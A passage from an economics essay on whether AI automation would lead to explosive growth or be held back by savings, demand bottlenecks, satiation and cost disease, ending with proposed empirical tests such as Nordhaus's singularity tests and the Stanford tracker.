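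The faster machines lose value, the more output must go to replacing them. A chip that is obsolete after five years loses about 20% of its value each year. If all capital depreciated that fast, 30% annual growth would require investing half of all output, even with a capital-to-output ratio of 1. Technical progress can reduce the investment needed by making each dollar of machines more productive, which lowers the ratio.

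Using the same numbers, suppose the owners in Imas's example save 80% of their whole incomes and the workers save 10%. With a labour share of 5%, the economy saves 76.5% of its income. If firms invested all of those savings and the capital-output ratio stayed at 3, output would grow by about 20% a year. In Imas's example, output falls by about half, although the owners are just as thrifty. The outcome depends on whether firms want to borrow what the owners save.

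### Domar's condition

In 1946 the American economist Evsey Domar worked out what it would take for firms to keep all their capital in use. He noticed that the money firms spend on a new factory supports sales only in the year they spend it, but the factory adds to what the economy can produce every year afterwards.

Suppose an economy can produce $100 a year, households save a fifth of their income, and it takes $4 of capital to produce $1 a year. Leave wear aside. Firms invest the $20 that households save, so everything sells, and the new capital raises next year's capacity to $105. If firms invest $20 again, income settles at the level where households save $20, which is still $100. The economy now has $5 of idle capacity, although investment hasn't fallen. To keep everything busy, firms have to invest $21, then about $22, and so on. Domar's condition is that investment and output must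 both grow at

g = s / v

where s is the share of income that people save and v is again the capital-output ratio. Here that is 0.20 / 4, or 5% a year.

Domar agreed with Mummery and Hobson that saving could leave a country with surplus plant, but he argued that the cure was more investment. The $5 of idle capacity makes each firm think it has built too much, even though firms as a group have invested too little. If they cut investment to $19 the year after, capacity rises to $110 while income falls to $95.

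The condition is much harder to meet when growth is explosive. Suppose people save 60% and the ratio is 2, so the economy can grow by 30% a year. Capacity goes from $100 to $130, and investment has to rise from $60 to $78. If investment rises by only 10%, to $66, spending will be $110 and about 15% of capacity will stand idle. A 10% rise in investment would be good by ordinary standards, but here it produces a slump. Tugan-Baranovsky's economy avoids such a slump only if the firms that build machines this year are right to expect the others to build far more next year.

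Domar's arithmetic leaves out interest rates and assumes that firms use a fixed amount of capital per unit of output. In practice, a central bank could cut interest rates when capacity stood idle, and firms would find uses for the cheaper capital. Solow's growth model lets firms change how much capital they use with each worker, but it assumes that savings are invested, so it does not show that firms would invest enough to keep capacity in use.

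### Who would do the saving?

If savings are scarce, it matters whose income automation reduces. In *Robots Are Us* (2015), Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff and two colleagues modelled an economy in which automation leads to decline. Programmers write code that lets machines do the work. Once firms can keep and reuse old code, they need less new code, and programmers' pay eventually drops. The young save out of their wages, and the old spend all their wealth.

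Suppose output is $100 per generation. The young earn $60 and save half, which leaves $30 of capital for the next period. The old receive and consume the other $40. Then automation raises output to $110 but cuts the pay of the young to $40. They still save half, now $20, and the old consume the other $70. Everything still sells and everyone has a job, but the next generation starts with a third less capital. If output then falls, wages and saving may fall again.

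In the model of Benzell and colleagues, the economy declines because people consume too much and invest too little. That is closer to the opposite of a glut, although they wrote that smart machines "undermine their customer base". A central bank would not help by trying to raise spending. Moving income from the old to the young would help, and Benzell and colleagues favoured redistribution of that sort.

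The result depends on owners who spend everything before they die. Retired people on modest savings behave a bit like that, but the very rich leave large estates, and they would own much of the AI. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, let owners save and ask when automation can pay for itself. They define a surplus:

breakaway surplus = saving out of non-labour income − the investment that automation requires

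Non-labour income is what physical capital and "artificial labour" (AI and robots that do people's jobs) earn. The required investment covers the cost of replacing whatever wears out and automating further tasks. When non-labour income is at least as large as the required investment, automation no longer needs workers' savings. Edhan and Hellman call this breakaway.

Suppose output is $100, the required investment is $20, and workers save 10 cents of each dollar they earn while owners save 40 cents. With a labour share of 60%, owners save $16 and workers save $6, which is enough only because workers save too. If the labour share drops to 50%, owners save $20 by themselves, and the economy reaches breakaway.

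Edhan and Hellman found that automation can bring breakaway closer even while it lowers output. In the example, suppose clumsy automation cuts output to $96 and the labour share to 45%. Owners receive $52.80 and save about $21, which covers the $20. A society could therefore become poorer and still be able to pay for the next round of automation. This result assumes that automation continues even when it lowers output. Edhan and Hellman specify how much new automation each year requires instead of deriving it from firms' search for profit, and firms would have little reason to replace people with machines that did the work worse at the same cost.

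Passing the threshold once isn't enough, because the cost of automating further tasks may rise. In Edhan and Hellman's benchmark, this cost is inversely proportional to the share of tasks that people still do. Automating another percentage point of tasks costs five times as much when a tenth of tasks remain human as when half do. Edhan and Hellman let the required pace slow as full automation approaches, which keeps the cost from growing without limit. They also show that an investor who expects wages to shrink would start to rely less on workers' savings while those savings were still useful.

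Workers' savings were probably never the main source of finance, and Britain industrialised during Engels' pause almost without them. Financing growth without them should be easier in an economy where AI raises owners' incomes, so a shortage of savings seems more likely to slow explosive growth than to reverse it.

Breakaway also doesn't require workers to become poor. Most jobs combine several tasks, and Edhan and Hellman count a job as gone only when machines can do all of its core tasks. If machines can do 90% of tasks, spread at random, a job with ten core tasks has only a 35% chance of disappearing. Whether wages rise or fall as artificial labour accumulates depends on how easily it can substitute for people. Automation might therefore finance itself while workers still earn and buy a great deal.

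A surplus of saving shows that firms could pay for further automation, but it leaves open Domar's and Kalecki's question of whether firms will want to build as much as owners save. If they don't, a larger surplus means a deeper slump.

### The demand bottleneck

Rungcharoenkitkul, an economist at the BIS, gives the best argument that firms would stop wanting to build. In his working paper of October 2026, growth ends because innovation is no longer profitable. The argument does not rely on sticky prices, hoarded cash or a central bank that cannot cut interest rates.

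In the model described in the BIS's 2026 annual report, AI capital can take over a growing share of tasks. Worker households spend a larger share of their income than households that own capital. Firms decide whether to pay for the next innovation by comparing its cost with the profits they expect from it, and new firms enter as long as innovation is worth the money. As automation advances, income moves from workers to owners and more of output goes into further AI investment, so the consumer market shrinks relative to the economy. Firms anticipate this and conclude that automating the next task won't repay its cost, so productivity stalls even though the technology could go further.

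The BIS varied how far automation can spread and how much innovation depends on consumers. It got four scenarios:

| Scenario | Growth of output | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Stays at 2% a year | Higher than in the demand bottleneck |
| Bounded productivity boost | Permanently above 2% by a constant margin | Higher than in the demand bottleneck |
| Transformative AI | Keeps accelerating | Falls towards zero |
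| Demand bottleneck | Rises at first, then drops below 2% | Falls, though less than with transformative AI |

The labour share falls less in the demand bottleneck scenario than in the transformative AI scenario because automation stops partway, leaving workers the tasks that firms no longer find worth automating. Growth ends up below its old rate because the consumers whose spending rewarded ordinary innovation have also lost income. The BIS plots growth up to 2060 on a scale that ends at 5% a year, so even in the scenario where growth accelerates, it apparently stays far below 30% for the next few decades.

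*The AI Layoff Trap* takes a similar worry to its limit, describing firms that automate their way to "boundless productivity and zero demand". Firms in the BIS model would stop before that point, once they saw the market shrinking, so the bottleneck in that model is more believable but less extreme.

The difficulty is explaining why firms can't sell to each other. Suppose an innovation costs $1.50 and brings in 1% of consumer spending for ten years, a fifth of it profit, with no interest and with consumer spending constant. Now suppose AI doubles output and most of the increase goes into investment.

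| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | $100 | $200 |
| Consumption | $80 | $90 |
| Investment | $20 | $110 |
| Ten years' profit from consumers | $1.60 | $1.80 |
| Ten years' profit if the innovator also wins 1% of investment | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| Cost of the innovation if it stays the same | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Cost of the innovation if it rises with output | $1.50 | $3.00 |

Consumption drops from 80% of output to 45%, but consumers still spend more dollars than before, so the innovation is worth more. If its cost stays at $1.50, there is no bottleneck. A bottleneck appears only if the cost of innovating rises with the economy, as many growth models assume, and innovators earn little from sales to firms. The innovation then earns $1.80 and costs $3.00. If innovators earn as much on sales to firms as on sales to consumers, the innovation earns $4.00, which is more than its $3.00 cost,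 and automation continues.

Sales to firms might earn less than sales to households because a handful of AI companies that buy nearly all the machines could bargain hard, copy a useful innovation or make their own, which households can't do. But the chip maker Nvidia sells mostly to a small number of very large companies and has kept about 70 cents or more of each dollar of sales after the cost of making its chips. This is good evidence that selling to large companies can reward innovation well, at least for now.

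One could repeat Luxemburg's argument here and object that these companies buy chips only because they expect consumers, or firms that serve consumers, to pay for AI later, so the profits on chips depend on the consumer market after all. Kalecki's answer still applies. The chain of purchases can continue without ever reaching a consumer, provided that each buyer expects the next one to be there. Such a chain is more fragile than one that ends with consumers, because a loss of confidence at any link makes every earlier purchase a mistake. This fragility is a good reason to expect sudden slumps in an economy made of machines, but a weaker reason to expect a permanent stall, since firms that foresaw a large market for machines would keep innovating for it.

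The bottleneck depends on how much innovation relies on consumers. The BIS lists this among the parameters that nobody knows today, along with how quickly competition erodes AI companies' profit margins and how fast their products become obsolete. Rungcharoenkitkul has shown that a stall is possible with full employment and sensible policy, which neither Malthus nor Sismondi managed to show, but the BIS doesn't estimate how likely that is.

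The stall is more likely when the capital-output ratio is high. With a ratio of 2, growth of 30% leaves only 30% of output for consumption, so the consumer market would be small compared with the economy, as Rungcharoenkitkul fears. With a ratio of 1, it leaves 65%, not far below today's share, and consumer spending would grow by 30% a year once the shares had settled. Cheap and productive machines would therefore ease the shortages of both savings and consumers, provided that the people who received the income wanted to spend it.

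## Would people run out of things they want?

Ricardo thought rich people would always want something more, while the owners on Imas's island are content with ten fish and ten coconuts a day. If people eventually had enough of everything, firms might not find buyers for all they make. But people commonly get enough of one good after another and spend the rest of their income on other things. That can hold down growth even when firms sell everything they make.

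### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

In his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes expected living standards in rich countries to rise four- to eightfold within a century, after which people could meet their needs by working about fifteen hours a week. But he thought the desire for things that raise people above their neighbours might have no limit.

Keynes was about right on income, since American output per person is now roughly seven times its 1930 level. Hours fell much less than he predicted. The economic historian Robert Fogel estimated that paid work over a lifetime fell from 182,100 hours in 1880 to 122,400 in 1995 (reported in Wooldridge 2026, *AI is proving a 100-year-old prediction true*), a drop of a third over a period that began fifty years before Keynes wrote. Between 2000 and 2019, hours worked per American fell by only about 4%.

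People mostly found new things to buy. Fogel calculated that food, shelter and clothing took 74% of consumers' budgets in 1875, and that by 1995 leisure activities took 68%. This supports Ricardo, but these people were mostly wage earners who had been poor, so this is weaker evidence of what a billionaire would do with a second billion.

Even if working hours had fallen as far as Keynes predicted, there would have been no glut, because, as Ricardo told Malthus, people who prefer rest don't make the goods they would otherwise have bought. But cutting the working week from 40 hours to 15 over thirty years would lower annual growth by about three percentage points. If machines did all the work, shorter hours would no longer slow growth, which would depend on how much the machines' owners wanted.

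### Enough cloth, steel and cars

The evidence that people get enough of particular goods is much better. The economist James Bessen studied the American textile, steel and car industries. During the nineteenth century, machines took over about 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers grew. Cloth had been so expensive that most people owned few clothes, and they bought far more when it got cheaper. By the middle of the twentieth century they had plenty of clothes, and better machines mainly reduced the number of jobs. Employment in steel and car making also grew for decades while productivity rose, but later stopped growing or fell.

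Suppose 100 workers make all the cloth, and a new loom doubles what each can weave and halves the price. If people buy three times as much cloth, the industry needs 150 workers. A generation later, another loom doubles output per worker, but people buy only 20% more cloth, so the industry needs 90 workers. American textile workers also lost jobs to imports, but mostly after employment had already started to fall.

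### How much light is enough?

Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, uses light as an example to argue that demand has limits. Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014) repeats the economist William Nordhaus's calculation that people had to work about five hours to buy an hour of light from a 75-watt bulb, or its equivalent, at the time of the American Revolution, and less than a second in 1992.

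According to Imas, the real price of light fell 40,000-fold between 1800 and the 1990s. Garicano, quoted in New Savanna's *AI and economic growth* (2025), wrote that people don't use 40,000 times more light than in 1800 and suggested the increase was "maybe 100x". If so, spending on light would have fallen 400-fold.

Researchers who have tried to measure light use report much larger increases. Fouquet and Pearson's *Seven centuries of energy services* (2006) covers the price and use of light in the United Kingdom from 1300 to 2000. Visualizing Energy's *Long run consumption and price of energy services in the United Kingdom* uses later data from Fouquet, up to 2010. Tsao, Waide and Saunders's *The World's Appetite for Light* (2008) combines British estimates with data from other countries.

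| | Growth in light use since 1800 |
|---|---|
| Garicano's guess | 100 times |
| Visualizing Energy, per person in the UK | nearly 2,000 times |
| Fouquet and Pearson, per person in the UK | 6,500 times |
| Tsao and colleagues, per person in the UK | about 17,000 times |

The three estimates differ widely because nobody recorded how many candles and lamps people burned in 1800, or how efficiently. But all three are at least about twenty times Garicano's guess, so he greatly underestimated how much more light people would use.

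He was closer to the truth about how much light matters to the economy. By Fouquet and Pearson's figures, the price of light fell about 3,000-fold while each person used 6,500 times as much, so spending per person roughly doubled. Income per person rose 15-fold, so the share of income spent on light fell to about a seventh of its earlier level.

Tsao and colleagues concluded that people have spent a roughly constant share of output on light, about 0.7%, across three centuries and six continents, and found no sign that people were getting enough of it. A constant share fits their data as a whole, but their British figures imply a share of about 1.7% in 1800, 2.1% in 1900 and 0.3% in 2000. Offices and homes today are often lit at about 500 lumens per square metre, which Tsao and colleagues thought was enough for most tasks. Their totals also leave out light from screens, such as televisions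 and phones, so some new uses of light count as other goods.

The economist Arnold Kling, whose column New Savanna reprints, thought light was a poor comparison for AI because light didn't make the rest of the economy more productive. He preferred the electric motor, which eventually raised productivity faster in manufacturing than in health care or education.

### When half the economy becomes almost free

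Uneven progress like this slows growth without causing a glut. Suppose half of all spending goes to machine-made goods and half to services that people provide, such as care and teaching. The gain from better machines depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people replace one thing with another. If this elasticity is 0.5, a 1% fall in the price of goods relative to services leads people to buy only about 0.5% more goods relative to services, so they spend a smaller share of their income on goods.

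With an elasticity of 0.5, total output is

Y = 1 / (½ / G + ½ / S)

where G is the output of goods and S the output of services, each measured relative to its starting level. As G grows without limit, ½ / G shrinks to nothing and Y approaches 2 × S. If the output of services doesn't change, total output can at most double.

The workers who used to make goods could also move into services, which would raise S. If they did the work as well as the people already there, the gains would be larger:

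| Output per worker in goods | Total output if nobody changes jobs | Total output if workers move freely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 133 | 137 |
| 10 | 182 | 231 |
| 100 | 198 | 331 |
| Unlimited | 200 | 400 |

Doubling output over 15 years means growth of 4.7% a year, and quadrupling it means 9.7%. Retraining displaced workers could therefore matter as much to growth as the technology itself. Either way, the gain happens once, and growth then falls back to the rate at which services improve.

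Everything sells in both columns. But when nobody changes jobs and goods workers become 100 times as productive, goods fall from half of spending to 1%. GDP statistics weight each product's growth by its share of spending, so doubling the output of goods again would add at most about one percentage point to measured growth.

The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives a similar example, in which AI speeds up writing 100-fold but doesn't speed up construction. It estimates that the economy might only double, because writing is a poor substitute for buildings.

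### Cost disease and weak links

William Baumol described how the price of such services rises. Garicano, in Silicon Continent's *Can AI solve Europe's problems?*, retells his example of a string quartet, which needs the same four players for the same time as it did 200 years ago. Suppose a factory worker makes ten mugs an hour, which sell for $1 each, and a haircut takes an hour and costs $10. If the factory worker's output and pay both double, hairdressers will leave for the factory unless they also earn $20 an hour, so a haircut now costs $20, although cutting hair is no harder than before. This is called Baumol's cost disease, a misleading name because nobody here is worse off, and the factory worker can still buy a haircut with an hour's pay.

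Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the idea to tasks. They call tasks weak links when each is essential and others substitute for it poorly, so that the scarcest task limits output. They ask how much output would rise if machines became infinitely good at some tasks and nothing else changed:

gain = (1 / (1 − s)) ^ (σ / (1 − σ))

where s is the share of GDP that now pays for those tasks and σ is the elasticity of substitution.

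| Tasks that machines do infinitely well | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All software (2% of GDP) | +1% | +2% | +6% |
| All cognitive work (a third of GDP) | just under +20% | +50% | +238% |
| Half the economy | +35% | +100% | +700% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3. They point out that computers' share of business income fell from about 4.3% in the late 1990s to about 3% now, even though computing power has grown enormously. If computers had been a good substitute for other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share on them. This is good evidence about computers that needed people to work alongside them, but weaker evidence about AI that could replace those people. The table shows how much the results depend on the number chosen.

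Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future, letting automation speed up the search for new ideas. If machines keep improving as they have across American business, income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its old trend. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at those tasks.

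Jones and Tonetti based their measure of past automation on answers from ChatGPT, which they call a "heroic measurement". They estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each does, but that lower bound drops to 0.1 points if automation was half as fast as ChatGPT's answers indicate.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey thinks weak links explain most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) mainly disputes the timing. It expects automation to come sooner than Jones does, so it forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. Neither side predicts a shortage of customers.

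### Ways past the limit

Machines could learn to do the remaining work. If productivity rises tenfold in both halves of the example, output rises tenfold. Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links, so most of the gains come late. Kling would bet that productivity in health care and education won't outrun demand for at least two or three decades.

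New goods could also replace the ones that stay expensive. Baumol's quartet still needs four players, but a recording lets them play to millions, and most people are happy with the recording most of the time. If people accepted machine-made substitutes so readily that the elasticity in the example rose from 0.5 to 2, a hundredfold gain in goods would raise output about 30-fold even if nobody changed jobs. But Jones and Tonetti note that invention can also add weak links, by creating new tasks that everyone depends on, such as repairing computers.

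### People and land

Some services may not be automated because people want other people to provide them. Jones and Tonetti suggest examples such as looking after a confused dementia patient through the night, running a kindergarten and playing professional sport. Garicano adds tourism, since a family-run vineyard or an Alpine guide can't serve a thousand times as many visitors. This preference can be strong enough that people still watch human chess players decades after computers began beating the best of them. It is much weaker for services such as tax preparation.

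The more people want services from other people, the less reason there is to fear a slump caused by falling wages. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation where some tasks always need people, machine-made output gets so cheap that workers eventually earn all income. A long-run forecast therefore can't easily combine a labour share near zero with an economy held back by a shortage of carers. Ricardo's hope that owners would spend their money on servants also relies on this preference for human services.

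Land is different because spending on it doesn't create jobs directly. If a town has 100 plots on the seafront and everyone gets ten times richer, it still has 100 plots, and they cost much more. The buyer's money goes to the seller, and GDP includes the estate agent's fee but not the price of the land. If owners of AI companies spent their gains bidding against one another for land, machines would stay idle unless the sellers bought something that machines make. The same problem arises when people satisfy the desire Keynes described, to be above their neighbours, by buying things that nobody can make more of.

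### What could very rich owners buy?

Imas suggests that AI could create new things for wealthy owners to want, such as AI companions, virtual reality and longer lives. People in 1900 didn't know they wanted air conditioning or video games either. But if a tenth of American output, about $3 trillion a year, went as extra income to the richest million households, each would have $3 million more a year to spend or invest. An AI companion that cost $2,000 a month would use up less than 1% of that.

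Products that take up the buyer's time are unlikely to create enough demand, because even a billionaire can watch only one film at a time. Products that work without the buyer's attention don't have this limit. An owner who wanted to live to 150 could pay for thousands of AI researchers, along with the laboratories and clinical trials they would need, and still want more. We can only guess whether many owners would spend this much, but a strong wish for a longer life is more plausible than a wish for a thousand coconuts a day.

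GDP would record only part of the benefit, because it includes what patients pay for a treatment but not the value to them of living longer. It can even fall when people gain. Garicano, interviewed in Epoch AI's *Not so simple macroeconomics of AI*, imagined AI giving everyone free medical and legal services. If people used to spend $20 of every $100 on these services, they would now get the same help for free, but the $20 would disappear from GDP until the doctors and lawyers found other work and households spent the money on what they produced. This could take years, since a neurosurgeon might have to become a plumber. If many services became free one after another, people could be far better off while GDP grew much more slowly than 30% a year.

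## What evidence would tell the two kinds of limit apart?

GDP could fall short of forecasts of explosive growth because some services became free, chips were scarce, a slump put people out of work, or firms stopped automating. The growth rate alone can't show which of these happened, but data on jobs, prices, interest rates and profits give more clues.

### What each condition would look like

Supply limits growth when machines and electricity are scarce, or when people shift their spending towards services that only humans can provide. These two cases look different in the data, so "supply limit" in the table covers only shortages of machines, chips, power or land.

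| | Supply limit | Spending shortfall | Demand bottleneck | Shift in spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle capacity and unemployment | Few idle machines, though displaced workers may be looking for jobs | Idle machines and workers in most industries | Few idle machines, because firms stop adding them | Idle capacity where goods got cheap, unfilled jobs elsewhere |
| Inflation | High, led by scarce inputs | Low, except perhaps at first | Up at first, then low | Cheap goods fall in price, services rise |
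| Real interest rates | High | Low, perhaps stuck at the lower bound | Up at first, then below their old level | Little changed |
| Investment as a share of output | High | Falls | Rises, then drops | Flat or falling, because machines get cheap |
| Profits | High for owners of scarce inputs | Weak in most industries | High on existing machines, low on the next innovation | Shrinking share for makers of cheap goods |
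| Labour share | Falls if machines replace workers | Often falls beforehand if automation caused the slump | Falls, then levels off | Holds up or rises |
| Computing power | Expensive and fully used | Cheap and partly idle | Cheap and in use, with few new orders | Ever cheaper, and a shrinking part of spending |

Idle machines are the most direct sign of a spending shortfall. Unemployment is a less reliable sign, because workers can lose their jobs while firms sell everything they make. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in 2030, even though the model has no spending shortfall.

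Inflation and real interest rates both depend on how much people want to spend compared with what the economy can produce. When firms have more profitable projects than savers can finance, they bid up interest rates and the prices of what they need. When savers have more money than firms want to borrow, rates fall and sellers offer discounts. If spending only shifts from mugs to haircuts, mugs can get cheaper and haircuts more expensive while average inflation stays at 2%.

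The investment share depends on how fast capital has to grow. If scarce supply holds growth at 10% a year and the capital-output ratio is 2, investment stays near 30% of output. In a demand bottleneck, the share could rise to 30% while automation spreads, then fall by about half as growth drops back to 2%.

Total profits can be high in a demand bottleneck, because owners still earn good returns on the machines they have. A firm might earn 20% a year on its existing robots and expect 2% from automating one more task. Whether growth continues depends on the second figure, but firms don't publish it. The closest available measures are research budgets, the number of start-ups and orders for new equipment.

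Telling the two limits apart for computing power requires looking at price and use together. If the hourly rent of a chip rises while companies use more chips, demand is growing faster than supply. If the rent falls while use grows, chips have probably just become cheaper to make. If both fall, demand is shrinking.

### Signs that mislead

A falling labour share is the sign that worries people most, but it is one of the least useful for telling the two kinds of limit apart. The share drops steeply in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, where growth is explosive by ordinary standards, and it also falls in a demand bottleneck. The difference appears only later, when the share stops falling in a bottleneck.

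Fornaro and Wolf describe an early phase of automation in which sticky wages produce an odd combination of fast productivity growth, a weak labour market and high inflation. A central bank that took the inflation as a sign of a supply limit would make unemployment worse.

There are other reasons to expect inflation early on. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) point out in the BIS bulletin *AI and the global economy* that data centres and rising share prices add to spending well before AI adds much to supply. In standard models, people who expect to be richer also spend more now, although fear of losing a job can reverse this. Strong sales in the first years may therefore come from the building boom itself and don't show that anyone will buy what the data centres produce.

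Shortages have a similar problem as evidence. According to the BIS, AI companies are running into shortages of electricity, advanced chips and grid equipment, and may respond by signing long contracts for future capacity. Suppose three companies each reserve power for a large data centre, hoping to win the same customers. The power company sees demand for three data centres, but the customers may need only one. A real shortage today can therefore lead to a surplus in a few years.

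The BIS also used its four growth scenarios to predict the natural rate of interest. It expects medium-term inflation pressure to move in the same direction as the natural rate.

| Scenario | Natural rate of interest | Inflation pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Stays where it was | No change |
| Bounded productivity boost | Rises | Up |
| Transformative AI | Rises | Up |
| Demand bottleneck | Rises, then falls below its starting level | Up, then down |

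In the last three rows, better technology makes new machines more profitable, so firms want to borrow more and interest rates rise. In a bottleneck, rates fall only once automation stalls, so rising rates in the first years are as consistent with a bottleneck as with explosive growth.

The differences would also be hard to measure. The BIS shows the natural rate in 2040 on a scale that ends at 2%, so all four scenarios lie within two percentage points of one another. The six estimates of the rate that the St. Louis Fed compared for the end of 2025 differed by more than that. Other forces move the rate too. In *What Next for r\*?*, Rachel (2025) attributes a fall of about five percentage points in advanced economies over half a century to changes in the supply of and demand for capital.

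### Sharper tests

Stimulus is a better test because it changes spending without changing productive capacity, at least at first. Suppose an economy produces $100 a year, and the government borrows $5 and gives it to households, who spend it. If spending is the limit, output rises by about $5 or more and prices hardly move. If supply is the limit, output stays at $100 and prices rise by about 5%, unless the central bank raises interest rates to prevent it.

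Supporting employment in an automation slump raises prices at first, so "stimulus without any inflation" is too strict a standard. A better test is how much output the economy gains for each point of inflation, and whether the inflation fades.

A permanent transfer of income from owners to workers might reveal a demand bottleneck. If firms stopped automating because consumers had too little to spend, a lasting increase in consumers' income should make the next innovation worth its cost, and growth should pick up after a few years. If savings are scarce, the same transfer would leave less to invest, and growth should slow. A one-off payment wouldn't reveal a demand bottleneck, since everyone may already have a job and the money would mostly raise prices. Nobody has tried a permanent transfer on anything like the necessary scale.

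Governments also don't hand out money at random. The United States sent most adults cheques of up to $1,400 in 2021, and inflation reached about 9% in mid-2022. That looks like a supply limit, but economists still disagree about how much of the inflation came from the cheques and how much from disrupted factories and the war in Ukraine.

Asking firms directly avoids some of this. The European Commission asks manufacturers every quarter what limits their production, with possible answers including weak demand, a shortage of workers and a shortage of materials or equipment. One industry's answer is little evidence either way, because Say's cloth merchant would complain of weak demand in any partial glut. If weak demand became the most common answer in nearly every industry, that would be good evidence of a spending shortfall. If software firms lacked customers while care homes lacked staff,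 spending would have shifted between industries.

Firms in a demand bottleneck might give neither answer. They would have customers for what they make and could get more machines, but they wouldn't expect to recover the cost of automating another task. A survey would have to ask which plans firms had dropped and why.

Aldasoro and colleagues describe a related method that uses a language model to count how many companies say in earnings calls that they plan to replace workers. The same method could count complaints about too few customers and about scarce inputs. But executives have a reason to blame inputs, since shareholders would rather hear that the company can't get enough chips than that it can't find buyers.

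Inventories are harder to exaggerate. The Hungarian economist János Kornai distinguished economies limited by resources from those limited by demand, and noticed that they accumulate different goods. Factories in socialist Hungary hoarded steel and spare parts because they couldn't count on getting more, whereas firms that lack customers accumulate finished goods. For AI, warehouses full of chips that can't be used for lack of electricity would suggest a supply limit, and installed chips sitting idle would suggest a shortage of demand.

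Another test is whether spending on AI rises as its price falls, a question the economist John Quiggin asks in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026). If the price drops by 90%, companies that used to spend $100 on AI will spend more than that only if they buy more than ten times as much.

| Use of AI grows | New spending | Elasticity of demand |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | $50 | 0.7 |
| 10 times | $100 | 1 |
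| 20 times | $200 | 1.3 |

The elasticity measures how strongly use responds to price. If it is above 1, AI takes a growing share of the economy as it gets cheaper, which explosive growth requires. If it is below 1, people spend a shrinking share of their income on AI even as they use more of it, as happened with light. Quiggin says the elasticity for computing has been close to 1 for decades, so information technology's share of the economy has barely changed. If that continues, he expects AI to transform fields such as coding and mathematics, but he expects investors to lose most of the money they put into giant data centres.

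This is probably the best single test for a shift in spending, but it has to exclude purchases that the industry finances itself. Chip makers and cloud companies have bought stakes in AI labs that promise to buy chips or computing power from them in return, which the BIS calls circular financing. Such purchases can grow for years without any new customer outside the industry. Measuring the price of a finished task also helps, because newer models may use much more computing to do the same job.

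The test can't rule out a bottleneck in its early years, when firms are still automating quickly and spending more on AI. It also can't show where the money comes from. In Citrini Research's example, a company quadrupled its AI budget by cutting its wage bill. That company would pass the test, but consumers would still have less to spend.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus proposed six tests of whether the economy showed signs of approaching a point after which computers and AI would make growth accelerate without end. He put the threshold at growth of 20% a year. All six tests concern supply.

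The reasoning is similar to that of the robot example. If machines can replace workers easily, capital's share of income should rise towards 100%, information technology should make up more and more of the capital stock, and productivity should grow faster and faster. Nordhaus also checked whether statisticians might be missing a productivity boom. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* has since turned three of his tests into a monthly tracker and added others. The last column gives the tracker's readings for July 2026.

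| Test | Nordhaus's result | Stanford tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | Dropped, hard to measure |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive, but about a century away | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Negative | Dropped, could go either way |
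| Information technology's share of capital is rising | Positive, but over a century away | Mild to strong evidence |
| Official figures miss productivity growth | Negative | Dropped, hard to measure |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. In his numerical example, growth starts to accelerate when capital earns more than 80% of income. That share was rising by about half a percentage point a year, so it would take 80 years to rise from 40% to 80%.

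Nordhaus's tests showed that the boom had not started by the time his data ended, in some cases around 2014. They were much weaker as a forecast, because extrapolating a slow trend for a century assumes that nothing will speed it up, whereas forecasters of explosive growth predict a sudden speed-up. In a forum discussion of the paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter also objected that Nordhaus relied on a fairly small amount of short-term data and a model with strong assumptions about technology.

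The Stanford researchers dropped the capital-output ratio because automation could raise or lower it. Firms may accumulate machines before those machines produce much, which raises the ratio, but machines that can do everything should eventually produce more per dollar, which lowers it. The robot example and Fornaro and Wolf's model also disagree about whether the ratio rises or falls.

One of the additions would be a good test of Tugan-Baranovsky's economy. The researchers trace how much of each dollar that customers spend on a product goes to capital, counting every stage of the supply chain. Suppose a chip sells for $100. The maker pays $30 to its workers, keeps $30 and buys $40 of materials. The materials supplier pays $30 to its workers and keeps $10. Capital ends up with $40, or 40%. A figure of 100% for electronics would mean that machines were making machines without even Tugan-Baranovsky's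 last worker. So far the figure for electronics is flat or slightly falling.

In July 2026, two of the tracker's twelve indicators counted as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral. The two strong ratings are weaker evidence than the label suggests because of how the researchers set the baseline. They fit a trend to the years up to 2019, hold it flat from 2010 and check whether recent figures are unusually high. An indicator that had been rising steadily since the 1990s could therefore score as strong evidence even if AI had changed nothing. Capital's share of income is one such case, since the tracker describes it as continuing a long upward trend.

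Neither set of tests can separate the two kinds of limit, because an economy heading for a demand bottleneck would pass the same tests before it stalled. Capital's share would rise, software would make up more of the capital stock, and growth would pick up for a while. After the stall, the capital share would still be high and growth would be back at or below its old rate. The July readings show high capital shares and ordinary growth, which fits this pattern but fits an ordinary economy with a slowly falling labour share just as well.

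### Interest rates as a forecast of AI

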